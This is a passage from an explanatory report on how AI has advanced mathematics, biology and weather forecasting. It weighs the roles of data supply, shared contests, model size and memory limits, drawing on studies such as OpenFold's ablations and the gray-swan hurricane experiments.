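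Alpöge began with a plan to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, according to his account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there Claude made most of the progress and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The contrast with August suggests that Alpöge's choice of direction mattered, although Claude may also have become more capable in the meantime.

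### Proofs that nobody understands yet

If pure mathematics aims at human understanding, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, a correct proof is only part of what mathematicians want. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs have given nobody any insight. The Riemann proof is hard to learn from, and it would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short summary "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously.

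Their definition captures what makes a proof valuable, but mathematicians now know the Riemann hypothesis is true and can build on it. They may also come to understand the proof. In October an OpenAI proof settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked the argument. When Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of another OpenAI proof, Claude produced one. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the Riemann proof too.

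Mathematicians also appear to rely on these models in their own work. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher because some authors don't disclose it.

### The same models in the laboratory

No program can check a claim about a living cell the way Lean checks a proof, so ideas from general-purpose models have to be tested in experiments, which are slow. Experiments have supported a few of them, including the two drugs Co-Scientist suggested for liver scarring. Google's researchers also asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of its suggestions inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish.

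Another test used a question whose answer was known but unpublished. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, and had found that the DNA attaches itself to tails from a variety of viruses. The group put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked the same explanation first within two days. The test was nearly blind, but the system could read the group's earlier papers, which contained part of the answer.

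According to Stanford HAI's April 2026 AI Index, few discoveries of this kind had yet been confirmed. The cases above also differ in scale from those in mathematics, since a drug that works on cells in a dish is only a lead, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be final.

Newer work in biology has advanced fastest where a computer can check the results. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how a general-purpose research model rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source programs that predict or design proteins and other molecules. In just under four weeks, it made them about four times faster on average. This resembles the mathematical work because the model could run the old and new versions side by side and compare their speed and output. The speedup is a real help to biologists, but it is an advance in software and adds nothing to what they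 know about proteins.

Claude has designed proteins too, by running such programs much as a human designer would, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 for each target. Finding out whether those designs work requires laboratory tests. Anthropic has announced a protein design competition with Adaptyv that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

A field that can test more ideas can tolerate more bad ones. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time can still be useful in mathematics, because Lean can check hundreds of attempts. At the same success rate, a laboratory that can test only five drugs has a 95% chance of finding none that work.

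## How far does the supply of data explain the successes?

Weather forecasters and protein researchers both had large public data archives that took decades to build. A common explanation for AI's uneven record in science is that few other fields have anything comparable. Mathematicians could use a proof checker in place of measurements, an option that forecasters and protein researchers did not have.

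Ewan Birney, a senior scientist at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, writes in *AlphaFold: where will the next AI breakthrough come from?* that "all the AI talent in the world can't solve scientific problems without data". Crystallographers helped supply such data by insisting that their colleagues deposit new structures in the Protein Data Bank. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, looked at several leading scientific models and found that each relied on a large, well-kept dataset, people who knew both AI and the science, and computing power. It considers the dataset the main requirement. Stanford HAI observes that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, rather than in those with the most sophisticated physics-based models.

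The best argument for this view is that methods spread much faster than data. Within a year of AlphaFold 2's contest win, an academic team had a system approaching its accuracy, and several groups built near-copies of AlphaFold 3 just as quickly. Nobody could repeat the fifty years of experiments behind the PDB that fast. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* cites an expert estimate that recreating the archive would cost $15 billion. If any capable team can soon obtain the method, the fields that gain most should be those that already have the data.

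The argument that the supply of data explains the successes rests on a handful of fields, which had other advantages too. Data sets also differ in more than size. A large archive can consist mostly of near-copies of the same case. Another can cover every kind of case but record them inconsistently, and a third can be large, varied and consistent but come from an inaccurate simulation. Researchers can test the effect of some of these differences by retraining a successful model with part of its data removed.

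### Fewer protein structures, or fewer kinds

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 without the code needed to train it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the system, trained it from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. They then retrained it on much smaller sets of proteins. They drew some sets at random and limited others to certain types of fold from a standard catalogue of 1,385. Two further runs used mainly proteins made of helices, where the backbone coils, or mainly proteins made of sheets, where stretches of backbone lie side by side.

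| Training data | Protein chains | Accuracy (lDDT, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | about 132,000 | 83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 64 |
| 10% of fold types | about 6,400 | 68 |
| 5% of fold types | about 2,000 | 57 |
| Mainly helices | 15,400 | 69 |
| Mainly sheets | 21,100 | 71 |

Trained on under 8% of the chains, the model came within about two points of the accuracy it reached with all of them. It still scored slightly higher with 1,000 chains than the first AlphaFold's median of 62 at CASP13, though on a different set of proteins.

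Losing variety did more damage, as the 2,000 chains from a few fold types gave a worse model than 1,000 chains drawn at random. Even then, the failures were milder than one might expect. The model trained mainly on helices put the sheets of an unfamiliar protein in roughly the right place, but not precisely enough for a standard program to recognise them.

These results seem to weaken the data explanation, since most of the PDB looks unnecessary, but they have two limitations. Ahdritz and colleagues stopped the small runs early, before models learn the rarer backbone shapes and which structures are energetically plausible, as the full model does. A random sample of a huge archive is also more varied than the first 10,000 structures scientists happened to measure, so a field can't assume that its own first 10,000 would do as well.

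The experiment also cut only the structures. Each remaining chain kept its alignment of related sequences, taken from databases that hold vastly more proteins than the PDB. AlphaFold 2 is much more sensitive to a shortage of related sequences, and its accuracy drops sharply when an alignment has fewer than about 30. *OpenFold* therefore calls the problem arguably solved only for natural proteins with deep enough alignments, and a 2024 review, *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, recommends improving the alignment to get a better prediction of a single protein. So the supply of data did matter, but much of the credit usually given to the expensive archive of structures belongs to the sequence databases, which were far cheaper to build.

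The PDB held 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote, more than the 1,000 protein chains that were enough to match the first AlphaFold. Yet in 2024 deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA structure, so the number of structures can't be the whole explanation. RNA structures may be less varied than protein structures, or their alignments less informative, but we can't tell which from retraining experiments on proteins.

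Another retraining experiment also suggests that the variety of the data matters. Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2's network on a version of the PDB without proteins' alternative shapes. The retrained network predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. Most of these differed only modestly from a shape it had seen, for example because one part of the protein had turned relative to another. It consistently failed on proteins that refold part of their chain into a completely different structure.

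### A weather model that had never seen a strong hurricane

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on the weather. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the records contain no example of it. To create one, the team removed the strong hurricanes from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model.

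Stronger tropical storms have lower air pressure at their centres. From ERA5's records for 1979 to 2015, the team removed every global snapshot in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This cut a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they made a second training set by removing a quarter of the snapshots at random while keeping the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

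The random cut did no harm. But the models trained without the strong storms forecast that the hurricanes would almost stop strengthening at about the level where their training data ended, with the pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. When the team started them from a hurricane already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. A forecaster would not have seen this fault in the usual scores, because these models predicted everyday weather, weaker storms and even the hurricanes' tracks as well as the others did.

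The archive still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, whereas a hurricane runs on the heat released by condensing water, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Strong hurricanes in another ocean did help. When the team removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the models could still forecast Category 5 storms there, though usually less well than with the full data.

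FourCastNet is an older model that makes single forecasts, so a newer one might do somewhat better. Sun and colleagues expect the same weakness in other models because they learn in much the same way.

A storm in April 2024 provided a natural version of the test. An area 100 km across around Dubai received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, and the most that ERA5 showed there during the training years was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm, while FuXi, another learned model, forecast less than 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked how the first two models could forecast more rain than their training data showed for the area.

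GraphCast and AIFS may have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they may have learned from similar storms elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, at similar latitudes around the northern hemisphere. The team examined which parts of the input influenced the rainfall forecast and trained the models further on altered data. The results supported translocation, and the team found no evidence of extrapolation. The team lacked the resources to retrain either model from scratch without those storms, so this evidence is less direct than that from the hurricane experiment. Together, the two studies suggest that a learned weather model can predict a local record if something like it has already happened somewhere else. ECMWF's physics-based model, which doesn't need such a precedent, also forecast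 the Dubai storm well.

### Why weather differs from other fluid problems

The atmosphere is a fluid, and forecasters work with equations much like those in the fluid studies that McGreivy and Hakim audited. Learned models have overtaken the standard method in weather forecasting, while most of the claimed victories in the audited studies came from comparisons with weak baselines. The amount of data doesn't explain this difference, because researchers studying a simple flow can run a solver to produce as many examples as their budget allows, while forecasters can't extend the record of past weather this way.

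Forty years of weather, sampled every six hours, gives only about 58,000 examples, and each is much like the one before. But they all come from the same planet, which makes forecasting easier to learn. The Alps are always in the same place, the Earth turns at the same rate, and the Sun's path through the seasons repeats each year, so forecasting tomorrow's weather is a slightly different case of a problem the network has trained on thousands of times. Each example also covers the whole globe, so training on storms over other countries can improve forecasts for Dubai.

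An engineer testing a new wing or a physicist studying a new plasma has no such advantage. The shape, speed and properties of the fluid may all differ from those in the training data. McGreivy and Hakim report serious concerns about whether learned solvers stay accurate under new conditions and stable in long calculations. Channing and Ghosh give the example of models trained on smooth flow that fail when the flow becomes turbulent. They put the shift from today's climate to a future one in the same category.

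The other difference is that physics-based weather forecasts, with their approximations for clouds and other small processes, have large errors to correct. For a simple flow in a box, the equations are known exactly and a solver with a fine enough grid gets almost the right answer, so a network can't improve on it much except by being faster.

### Measured and simulated answers

A learned model can correct an older method's errors only if its training data come from a more accurate source than that method. Suppose a physics-based weather model tends to run warm, and on Monday it forecasts 23 °C for Thursday. On Thursday the thermometers read about 20 °C, and the analysis records 20.3 °C. A network trained to predict Thursday's analysis from Monday's can learn to avoid most of the error, whereas one trained on the physics-based model's own three-day forecasts would learn to predict 23 °C.

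Most learned fluid solvers are like the second network. Their developers train them on a standard solver's output and test them against more of that output. Because the test treats the standard solver's output as correct, the network can at best equal it. McGreivy and Hakim therefore say that learned solvers might have an advantage only in speed. A network trained on a slow, fine-grid solver can still be more accurate than a fast, coarse-grid one, but this is also an advantage in speed, since the network reaches a given accuracy sooner.

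The same limit applies to GNoME, MatterGen and learned potentials, all trained on DFT calculations. Faster calculations are useful, but IFP points out that making a new functional material can take years, and a database of calculated energies, however large, doesn't include which recipes failed.

AlphaFold learned from measured structures, so its training didn't tie it to the errors of the old energy formulas. Weather is an intermediate case because ERA5 is partly measured and partly simulated. IFP warns that fitting a model to observations may produce states that no longer obey the conservation laws, and that a network could learn these errors. A network can also get the physics wrong when the data has it right. In ERA5's hurricanes, the wind and the pressure balance each other as theory requires. But the team that hid the strong hurricanes found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance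 within about 200 km of the centre, even when the model had trained on the full dataset.

ERA5's underestimate of hurricane strength also seems to persist in models trained on it. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast and the method behind WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025. The WeatherNext 2 method forecast location better for about 90% of the 41 storms scored. Both learned models made the winds too weak, while the physics-based ensemble came closer to ECMWF's operational analyses. Developers had given both models further training on those analyses, which show stronger winds than ERA5, but the intensities they forecast still resembled ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training data still influences the models, though their comparison can't separate this from other causes.

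Better measurements can help a model make use of coarse data. Google DeepMind's cyclone model, which also learned from a database of past storms, forecast storms' strength well from coarse global data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* concludes that such data contain more information about a storm's strength than researchers had recognised, so the model apparently needed the correct answers in the database to learn how to use that information.

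### Plenty of data, little progress

Plentiful data doesn't guarantee success. AI has not done well on simple fluid problems, even though data on them is plentiful. In cell biology, the foundation models that failed to beat simple rules had plenty of data, but mostly from undisturbed cells. Geneticists similarly have enormous collections of DNA sequences, but IFP notes that Evo 2, one of the largest models trained on them, can't yet handle illnesses caused by several mutations acting together. IFP suggests collecting more genetic data linked to people's traits.

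Astronomy is harder to judge. Stanford HAI's highlights for the field in 2025 are a collection of about 100 terabytes of observations, a model trained on more than 200 million stars, galaxies and other objects, and a new benchmark. They include no result comparable to AlphaFold's. Astronomers have had large surveys for decades, which counts against the idea that data alone bring a breakthrough, but the combined collection is recent and its effects may come later. Astronomers may also not need any single prediction as badly as biologists needed protein structures.

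Hassabis has often said that data isn't the problem, according to couteiral, who largely agrees about proteins. The PDB grew from around 140,000 structures in 2018 to roughly 240,000 in 2026, and many of the new structures nearly duplicate older ones. Couteiral accepts that this slow growth may help explain the slowdown since AlphaFold 2, but doubts that it is the main reason, because companies with so much money could have bought more data.

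The cost estimate for the PDB makes that less convincing. Isomorphic Labs has raised about $2.6 billion, roughly a sixth of the $15 billion that a second PDB would cost. A company wouldn't need to repeat every experiment, but it couldn't solve a data shortage simply by spending money either.

A better argument for Hassabis's view is that models can make some of their own data. Ahdritz and colleagues trained the full version of OpenFold partly on about 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, twice the number of distinct measured structures. They hid the parts that AlphaFold 2 had predicted with low confidence. AlphaFold 2's developers had used the same technique. It works when a model already gets many cases right and can identify which ones. Today's models often don't get many cases right for drugs in unfamiliar pockets, so they would mostly be training on their own mistakes.

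Couteiral's essay is less opposed to the data explanation than its main thesis suggests. It predicts that biological data will become more important and recommends collecting the kinds that evolution didn't supply. Couteiral and Birney disagree mostly about which data to collect, since both would expect little from another 100,000 structures of familiar proteins.

### Would a shared contest have been enough?

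Birney says AlphaFold was built on talent, open data and a well-run competition. Channing and Ghosh give more of the credit to the competition, CASP. They call its clear definition of the problem and consistent scoring the critical contribution, because these got a whole community working on the same obstacle.

The general form of this idea is the common task method, a name that Renaissance Philanthropy takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Researchers agree on a precisely defined task, a public dataset in a standard format, a numerical score and a running table of results. The statistician David Donoho claimed that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that have used this method systematically. His examples include speech recognition and automatic translation. Weather forecasting also fits reasonably well, because forecasters have long used common scores and each day's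 weather is a new blind test.

A contest can encourage progress by making clear what counts as success, so that a company with no background in biology can see where to aim. It also makes a weak baseline hard to hide, since all entrants face the same cases, and it can attract people quickly. The Vesuvius Challenge, launched in 2023, offered more than $1 million to anyone who could read a papyrus scroll that a volcanic eruption had turned to charcoal in AD 79. The winners trained learning algorithms on X-ray scans and recovered more than 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of the text. But the organisers released high-resolution scans along with the prize, so we can't tell from this success whether the contest or the data mattered more.

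CASP allows a better comparison because its blind tests cover RNA as well as proteins. By 2024 deep learning had transformed the results only for proteins, so a shared contest was evidently not enough. The earlier history of protein prediction suggests the same. Couteiral recalls that predictions hardly improved between about 2000 and 2010, although entrants had the contest and a growing archive. Progress resumed as sequence databases grew and researchers learned to infer from them which parts of a protein are in contact.

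Contests can even slow a field down. couteiral says that groups kept their advances secret until the next CASP because each wanted to come first, and that others had to rediscover those advances. Renaissance Philanthropy warns that chasing the top score can narrow the range of research that people consider legitimate, and that those who improve the dataset may get less recognition than those who win with it.

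Donoho's claim also has a selection problem. Without a good shared test, a field may have a method that works but that outsiders have no reason to believe in. Some of the link between contests and success therefore exists because contests make success visible. The fluid studies show the opposite case. Researchers had plenty of data but no agreed test, so they could report large speedups for years before anyone checked them. A contest would probably have exposed the weak baselines sooner, but it wouldn't have made the networks faster.

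### Making the missing data

Some of the missing data already exist. Channing and Ghosh describe research data scattered among laboratories in incompatible formats, with no career reward for the tedious work of organizing them. Pharmaceutical companies hold large private collections of proteins with drugs attached, along with measurements of how well each drug works. Agreeing on standards and opening such collections would cost far less than repeating the experiments, but the companies have commercial reasons to keep their data private.

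For other problems, someone has to make new measurements. IFP thinks automated laboratories suit this work when the experiment is well defined and researchers want to vary one thing at a time. It expects them to be less useful for exploratory work, where people often have to change the method or follow up a surprise.

The company Leash Bio tests huge numbers of small molecules at once by attaching a DNA tag to each, mixing them with a protein and reading the tags of those that stick. This produces a lot of data cheaply, but couteiral notes that it mainly shows whether a molecule binds, with little about how strongly and nothing about its position. The tag can also interfere with binding, so a molecule that would bind without it appears not to.

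OpenBind, a British government initiative, aims to supply the missing details. It uses the X-ray equipment at Diamond Light Source, the national synchrotron near Oxford, where robots soak protein crystals in newly made, unpurified compounds. According to couteiral, OpenBind plans to spend five years building the largest open collection of protein–ligand structures yet, adding a couple of thousand new complexes a week at full scale. Each structure should come with the ligand's affinity, a measure of how strongly it binds to the protein.

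At its planned rate of 2,000 structures a week, OpenBind would take about ten and a half weeks to match the PDB's record intake for 2025, which was 20,975 structures of all kinds. It is still far from that. The 717 structures released with its first model in August 2026 would take two or three days at the planned rate.

The number of structures may again matter less than their variety. Once a laboratory has good crystals of a protein, it can soak them in hundreds of compounds, but each new protein needs its own crystals. The collection will therefore probably gain ligands much faster than pockets. That would help with one known weakness of cofolding models, their failure to predict the effects of small chemical changes, such as the extra methyl group that made doramapimod bind far more strongly. To learn such effects, a model would need data on many near-identical molecules in the same pocket,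 each with a measured position and affinity. Such data would help less with pockets unlike any in the archive, where accuracy falls most.

Couteiral considers OpenBind more promising than tagged molecules, but worries that abundant data are seldom good and that large consortia tend to fade when interest or grant money runs out. The PDB has survived for half a century because public agencies kept funding it, even when nobody could have known that its data would be used to train AlphaFold.

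## Does model size or computing power hold other fields back?

The models that changed weather forecasting and structural biology were small and cheap to train, which suggests that model size is not the main reason other sciences lag. If it were, those sciences should be able to catch up fairly quickly, because a laboratory with enough money can rent computing power within days, while collecting new data takes years.

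GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, and AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million. Couteiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would take about 50,000 hours on one A100, a common graphics chip, or proportionally less time on many. At 2026 rental prices, that would cost about $80,000, which an ordinary research grant could pay for. The estimate includes only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

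Biology has larger models. Meta's ESM-2, which learns from protein sequences, has up to 15 billion parameters, and the DNA model Evo 2 has up to 40 billion. GPN-Star, a much smaller DNA model, comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026) gives GPN-Star's training time as several days and Evo 2's as several months. The table below assumes five days and three months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their current general-purpose models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is one of the few large ones whose makers have published both its size and its training time.

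| Model | Trained on | Parameters | Chips and training time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | weather | 37 million | 32 for about four weeks | about 21,500 |
| AlphaFold 2 | protein structures | 93 million | 128 processor cores for about 11 days | about 50,000 (couteiral's estimate for A100s) |
| GPN-Star | aligned genomes | 200 million | 8 for several days | about 1,000 |
| AIFS, early version | weather | under 300 million | 64 for about a week | about 11,000 |
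| ESM-2, largest version | protein sequences | 15 billion | 512 for 60 days | about 740,000 |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 40 billion | over 2,000 for several months | over 4 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | text | 671 billion | 2,048 for about two months | about 2.8 million |

The chips differ in speed, so only the large gaps in the last column mean much. The two weather models and AlphaFold 2 are near the bottom of the range.

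Cell biology and astronomy have weaker results than protein structure prediction, but they already have larger models than AlphaFold 2. Stanford HAI lists CellFM, a model of human cells with 800 million parameters, and AION-1, an astronomy model with up to 3.1 billion. These fields are therefore not held back by the lack of a network as large as AlphaFold 2's.

### When a larger model stops helping

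Researchers who train many models of different sizes often find that the error follows a simple formula, called a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error on unseen examples. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. In a protein, for example, several amino acids may work equally well at one position, so no model can always guess which one is there. The term A/N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from having too little data. Researchers find the values of E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to their results. A DeepMind team did this for text in 2022 and found that α was about 0.34, so making a model ten times larger reduces A/N^α to a bit less than half.

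Suppose, with invented numbers, that E = 1, A = 1,000, B = 5,000, and α and β are both ½, so that the formula divides by square roots:

| Parameters (N) | Training examples (D) | A/√N | B/√D | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 100 million | 400 million | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.35 |

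Making the smallest model a hundred times larger cuts the loss by 0.9. Doing it again cuts the loss by only 0.09, and with this much data no model can get below 1.5. Giving the middle-sized model four times as much data, as in the last row, helps far more than enlarging it again. It also takes much less computing. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the third row needs a hundred times as much as the second, and the last row only four times as much.

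A field with a fixed archive, such as weather forecasting, matches the first three rows. It would gain little from a huge network if having too few examples already caused most of the error.

Something similar happens with protein sequences, even though biologists have billions of them. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found diminishing returns as models grew, and a plateau in the training loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on repeated passes through the usual sequence database either improved less and less or began to overfit, and that adding sequences from environmental samples, such as soil and seawater, helped prevent this. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* describes models trained on yearly snapshots of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024.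 Their predictions of protein function improved with more data, unevenly but with no sign that the gains had run out.

### Protein models that get worse with size

According to the formula, a larger model may stop helping but never does harm. Protein language models break this rule on one important task.

These models learn from sequences much as a text model learns from sentences. ESM-2's training program hides some of the amino acids in a protein, and the model predicts them. Biologists then use the model to judge mutations. A mutation is probably harmful if the model gives the new amino acid a much lower probability than the original. Researchers can check how often these judgements are right using ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of the effects of many mutations on many proteins.

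*Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* reports that ESM-2's accuracy on ProteinGym's human proteins rises with size up to 650 million parameters, then falls at 3 billion and again at 15 billion. Similarly, in another model family, xTrimoPGLM, the 3-billion-parameter version beat those with 10 billion and 100 billion.

The larger models are still better at filling in hidden amino acids. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can make them worse at judging mutations. Suppose a medium-sized model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 0.6, a harmless replacement 0.2 and a harmful one 0.01. The usual score is the logarithm of the ratio of the replacement's probability to the original's. The harmless mutation scores ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.1 and the harmful one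 ln(0.01/0.6) = −4.1, so the score distinguishes them. A larger model may predict this protein's sequence so well that it gives the original 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other 19 amino acids. Every mutation at that position then scores about −7.5, whether it is harmful or not.

The numbers are invented, but Hou and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models predicted best when they gave a protein's natural sequence a moderate probability, and larger models tended to give it a higher probability.

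The lower loss was real, but it measured the wrong thing for this purpose. The largest models also don't necessarily know less about mutations. *Reverse Distillation* presents a way to separate what a large protein model has learned into what a smaller model in the same family has also learned and what is new. After this separation, larger models consistently outperformed smaller ones, which suggests that some of the problem lies in how researchers read information out of a large model.

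### Looking up relatives instead of memorising them

A model that takes a single protein sequence as input has to store information about thousands of protein families in its parameters. If it is also given an alignment of related sequences, it can use the patterns in the alignment and needs far fewer parameters. The alignment lowers E in the scaling formula, because a hidden amino acid is easier to predict when the input shows the same position in a thousand related proteins.

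MSA Pairformer works this way with 111 million parameters. Stanford HAI credits it with beating the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, but *Scaling down protein language modeling with MSA Pairformer* claims only strong performance at predicting the effects of mutations. The paper reports a clear lead in predicting which residues touch, where the model beat the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 by 6 percentage points. In tests that removed parts of the network one at a time, the paper also found that the model's triangle operations, which AlphaFold 2 shares, filter out indirect correlations between residues.

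The broader point about ProteinGym holds whichever model ranks first. *ProtMamba* (2025) lists ProSST, which uses protein structures, and PoET, which uses related sequences, as the leaders. The ProtMamba model also uses related sequences, and it roughly matched two older models whose training took more than ten times as much computing. Even models that work from a single sequence can need far less computing than the early ones did. *No Generation without Representation* (2026) describes Proust, a model with 309 million parameters that took 40 hours of computing on a recent Nvidia chip and was competitive with models that had used 50 to 200 times as much.

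The contrast is greatest for DNA. Evo 2's largest version has 200 times as many parameters as GPN-Star, and its training took thousands of times as many chip-hours. GPN-Star learns to fill in hidden DNA letters from alignments of whole genomes, using a family tree of the species to set how much weight each relative gets. Ye and colleagues tested whether GPN-Star could tell harmful changes in human DNA from harmless ones.

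GPN-Star beat Evo 2 in every comparison. It was also the best model tested at recognising disease-causing changes outside the protein-coding parts of genes, where the effects of changes are especially hard to judge. In some of these tasks, large genome models do worse than formulas for evolutionary conservation that biologists have used for two decades. In 31 laboratory experiments on human proteins, GPN-Star did slightly worse than models built specifically for proteins.

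These are the developers' own comparisons. Ye and colleagues also tested a practical use by adding GPN-Star's scores to an existing method that searches for genes linked to traits such as cholesterol level. The method then found 402 genes on average, up from 383. Adding more distant species to the training data did not always improve the results. A version trained on vertebrates was best for most changes to proteins, but one trained only on primates was best at finding the common variants that influence complex traits.

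Larger models can still have advantages. Larger versions of GPN-Star did modestly better than smaller ones. Evo 2 can do things that GPN-Star can't, such as writing new DNA, and it handles long insertions and deletions better, because these don't fit into a fixed alignment. A biologist who wants one model for many tasks may have good reason to choose the larger Evo 2.

### Where size has paid off

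Larger models help most when the data can grow with them. This is possible for learned interatomic potentials, because researchers can always run more DFT calculations. Meta trained a family of potentials called UMA on about half a billion arrangements of atoms and found that errors fell predictably as the model and the data grew together. The medium version has 1.4 billion parameters, which would normally make it too slow for simulations, since they need the forces calculated millions of times. But it uses only about 50 million of those parameters for any one arrangement.

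Microsoft's weather model Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast. Its developers trained it on simulations and old forecasts as well as reanalysis, which gave it much more data than ERA5 alone. They estimated that each tenfold increase in size lowered the error by around 5%. A 5% improvement matters in weather forecasting, but it is small for a tenfold increase in size. A larger model also doesn't necessarily improve every kind of forecast. Aurora missed about as many of the 2022 heat records as GraphCast did.

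Larger models have also been better at inventing new proteins. ProGen3, described in *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, has up to 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids. Its larger versions produced a wider variety of workable proteins than the smaller ones, and they gained more from additional training on laboratory measurements. This fits Hou and colleagues' explanation for the failures with mutations. A designer wants a model that covers many protein families well, and doesn't need it to rank every small change to one protein.

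General-purpose language models, which produced the mathematical results of 2026, depend on size more than any of these. Text is plentiful, and a proof checker lets developers turn computing power into new training examples. Mathematics is therefore the science where a shortage of computing power would most clearly have held AI back.

### Running out of memory

AlphaFold 2's 93 million parameters take up less than 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, so any modern graphics card can hold them. The intermediate results are harder to fit in memory.

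Each cell of the pair representation, AlphaFold 2's table of residue pairs, holds 128 numbers. For a stretch of 384 residues that makes 384 × 384 × 128, or about 19 million numbers, which is still easy to store. The triangle operations need more. One of them computes a weight for every pair of residues combined with every possible third residue, and does so four times in parallel:

384 × 384 × 384 × 4 ≈ 226 million numbers.

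In DeepMind's protein network, the numbers from one operation take up about 0.45 GB per block, at two bytes each. Working out how to adjust the parameters requires these numbers from all 48 blocks, which comes to nearly 22 GB. The processor cores that DeepMind used had 16 GB each. The team therefore kept only the output of each block and recalculated the rest when needed, which saves memory but takes longer. The team also trained the network on pieces of proteins, at first 256 residues long and later 384.

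Doubling the length of a protein makes the pair representation four times as large and the triangle operations eight times as large. At 3,000 residues, the weights in the calculation above would take up 216 GB if the program stored them all at once. Programs avoid this by processing them in portions, which again takes more time. Titin, a muscle protein and the longest in the human body, has about 34,000 residues. Its pair representation alone would need roughly 300 GB, nearly four times the memory of an 80 GB chip.

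Most proteins are short enough that memory did little to limit the prediction of single chains. Memory limits the prediction of large complexes more, because every added chain lengthens the input, and AlphaFold 3 gives each atom of a small-molecule drug its own row and column in its table of pairs. More computing power would clearly help with large complexes, but it would not give the model information about how an unfamiliar drug binds.

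Finer grids create a similar problem for weather models. One state of the atmosphere in GraphCast's format takes up almost 1 GB. Halving the spacing between points makes it four times as large, and going from AIFS's 31 km grid to the 9 km grid of the physics-based model would make it about 12 times as large. The computation needed for each training step grows at least in proportion. Training on longer forecasts takes still more memory or computation, because the program has to keep or recalculate intermediate results for every step of the forecast. Even at 31 km, ECMWF had to split each copy of an early AIFS across four chips.

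A forecasting centre with enough memory would still have too little fine-resolution data. ERA5 is too coarse, and ECMWF's operational analyses have had a 9 km grid only since 2016. A developer can train first on the coarse archive and then on the fine analyses, but the fine data cover only a decade, compared with more than four decades for the coarse data.

### The models scientists use

Stanford HAI finds that most AI models for science come from universities and governments, while companies dominate general-purpose AI. Companies also lead in weather and climate models.

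Universities can't match the computing budgets of the largest companies. The largest academic computing project in American history, at the University of Texas at Austin, will receive $457 million over ten years. According to the consultancy BCG (2026), one of the biggest cloud companies now spends about that much in a matter of weeks. A laboratory may lack the hardware even to run a finished model. The *GraphyloVar* paper, which describes another program for judging changes in DNA, left Evo 2 out of its comparison because Evo 2 needs a newer type of graphics chip than the team had. DeepSeek-V3 is free to download, but holding it in memory at one byte per parameter takes nine 80 GB chips.

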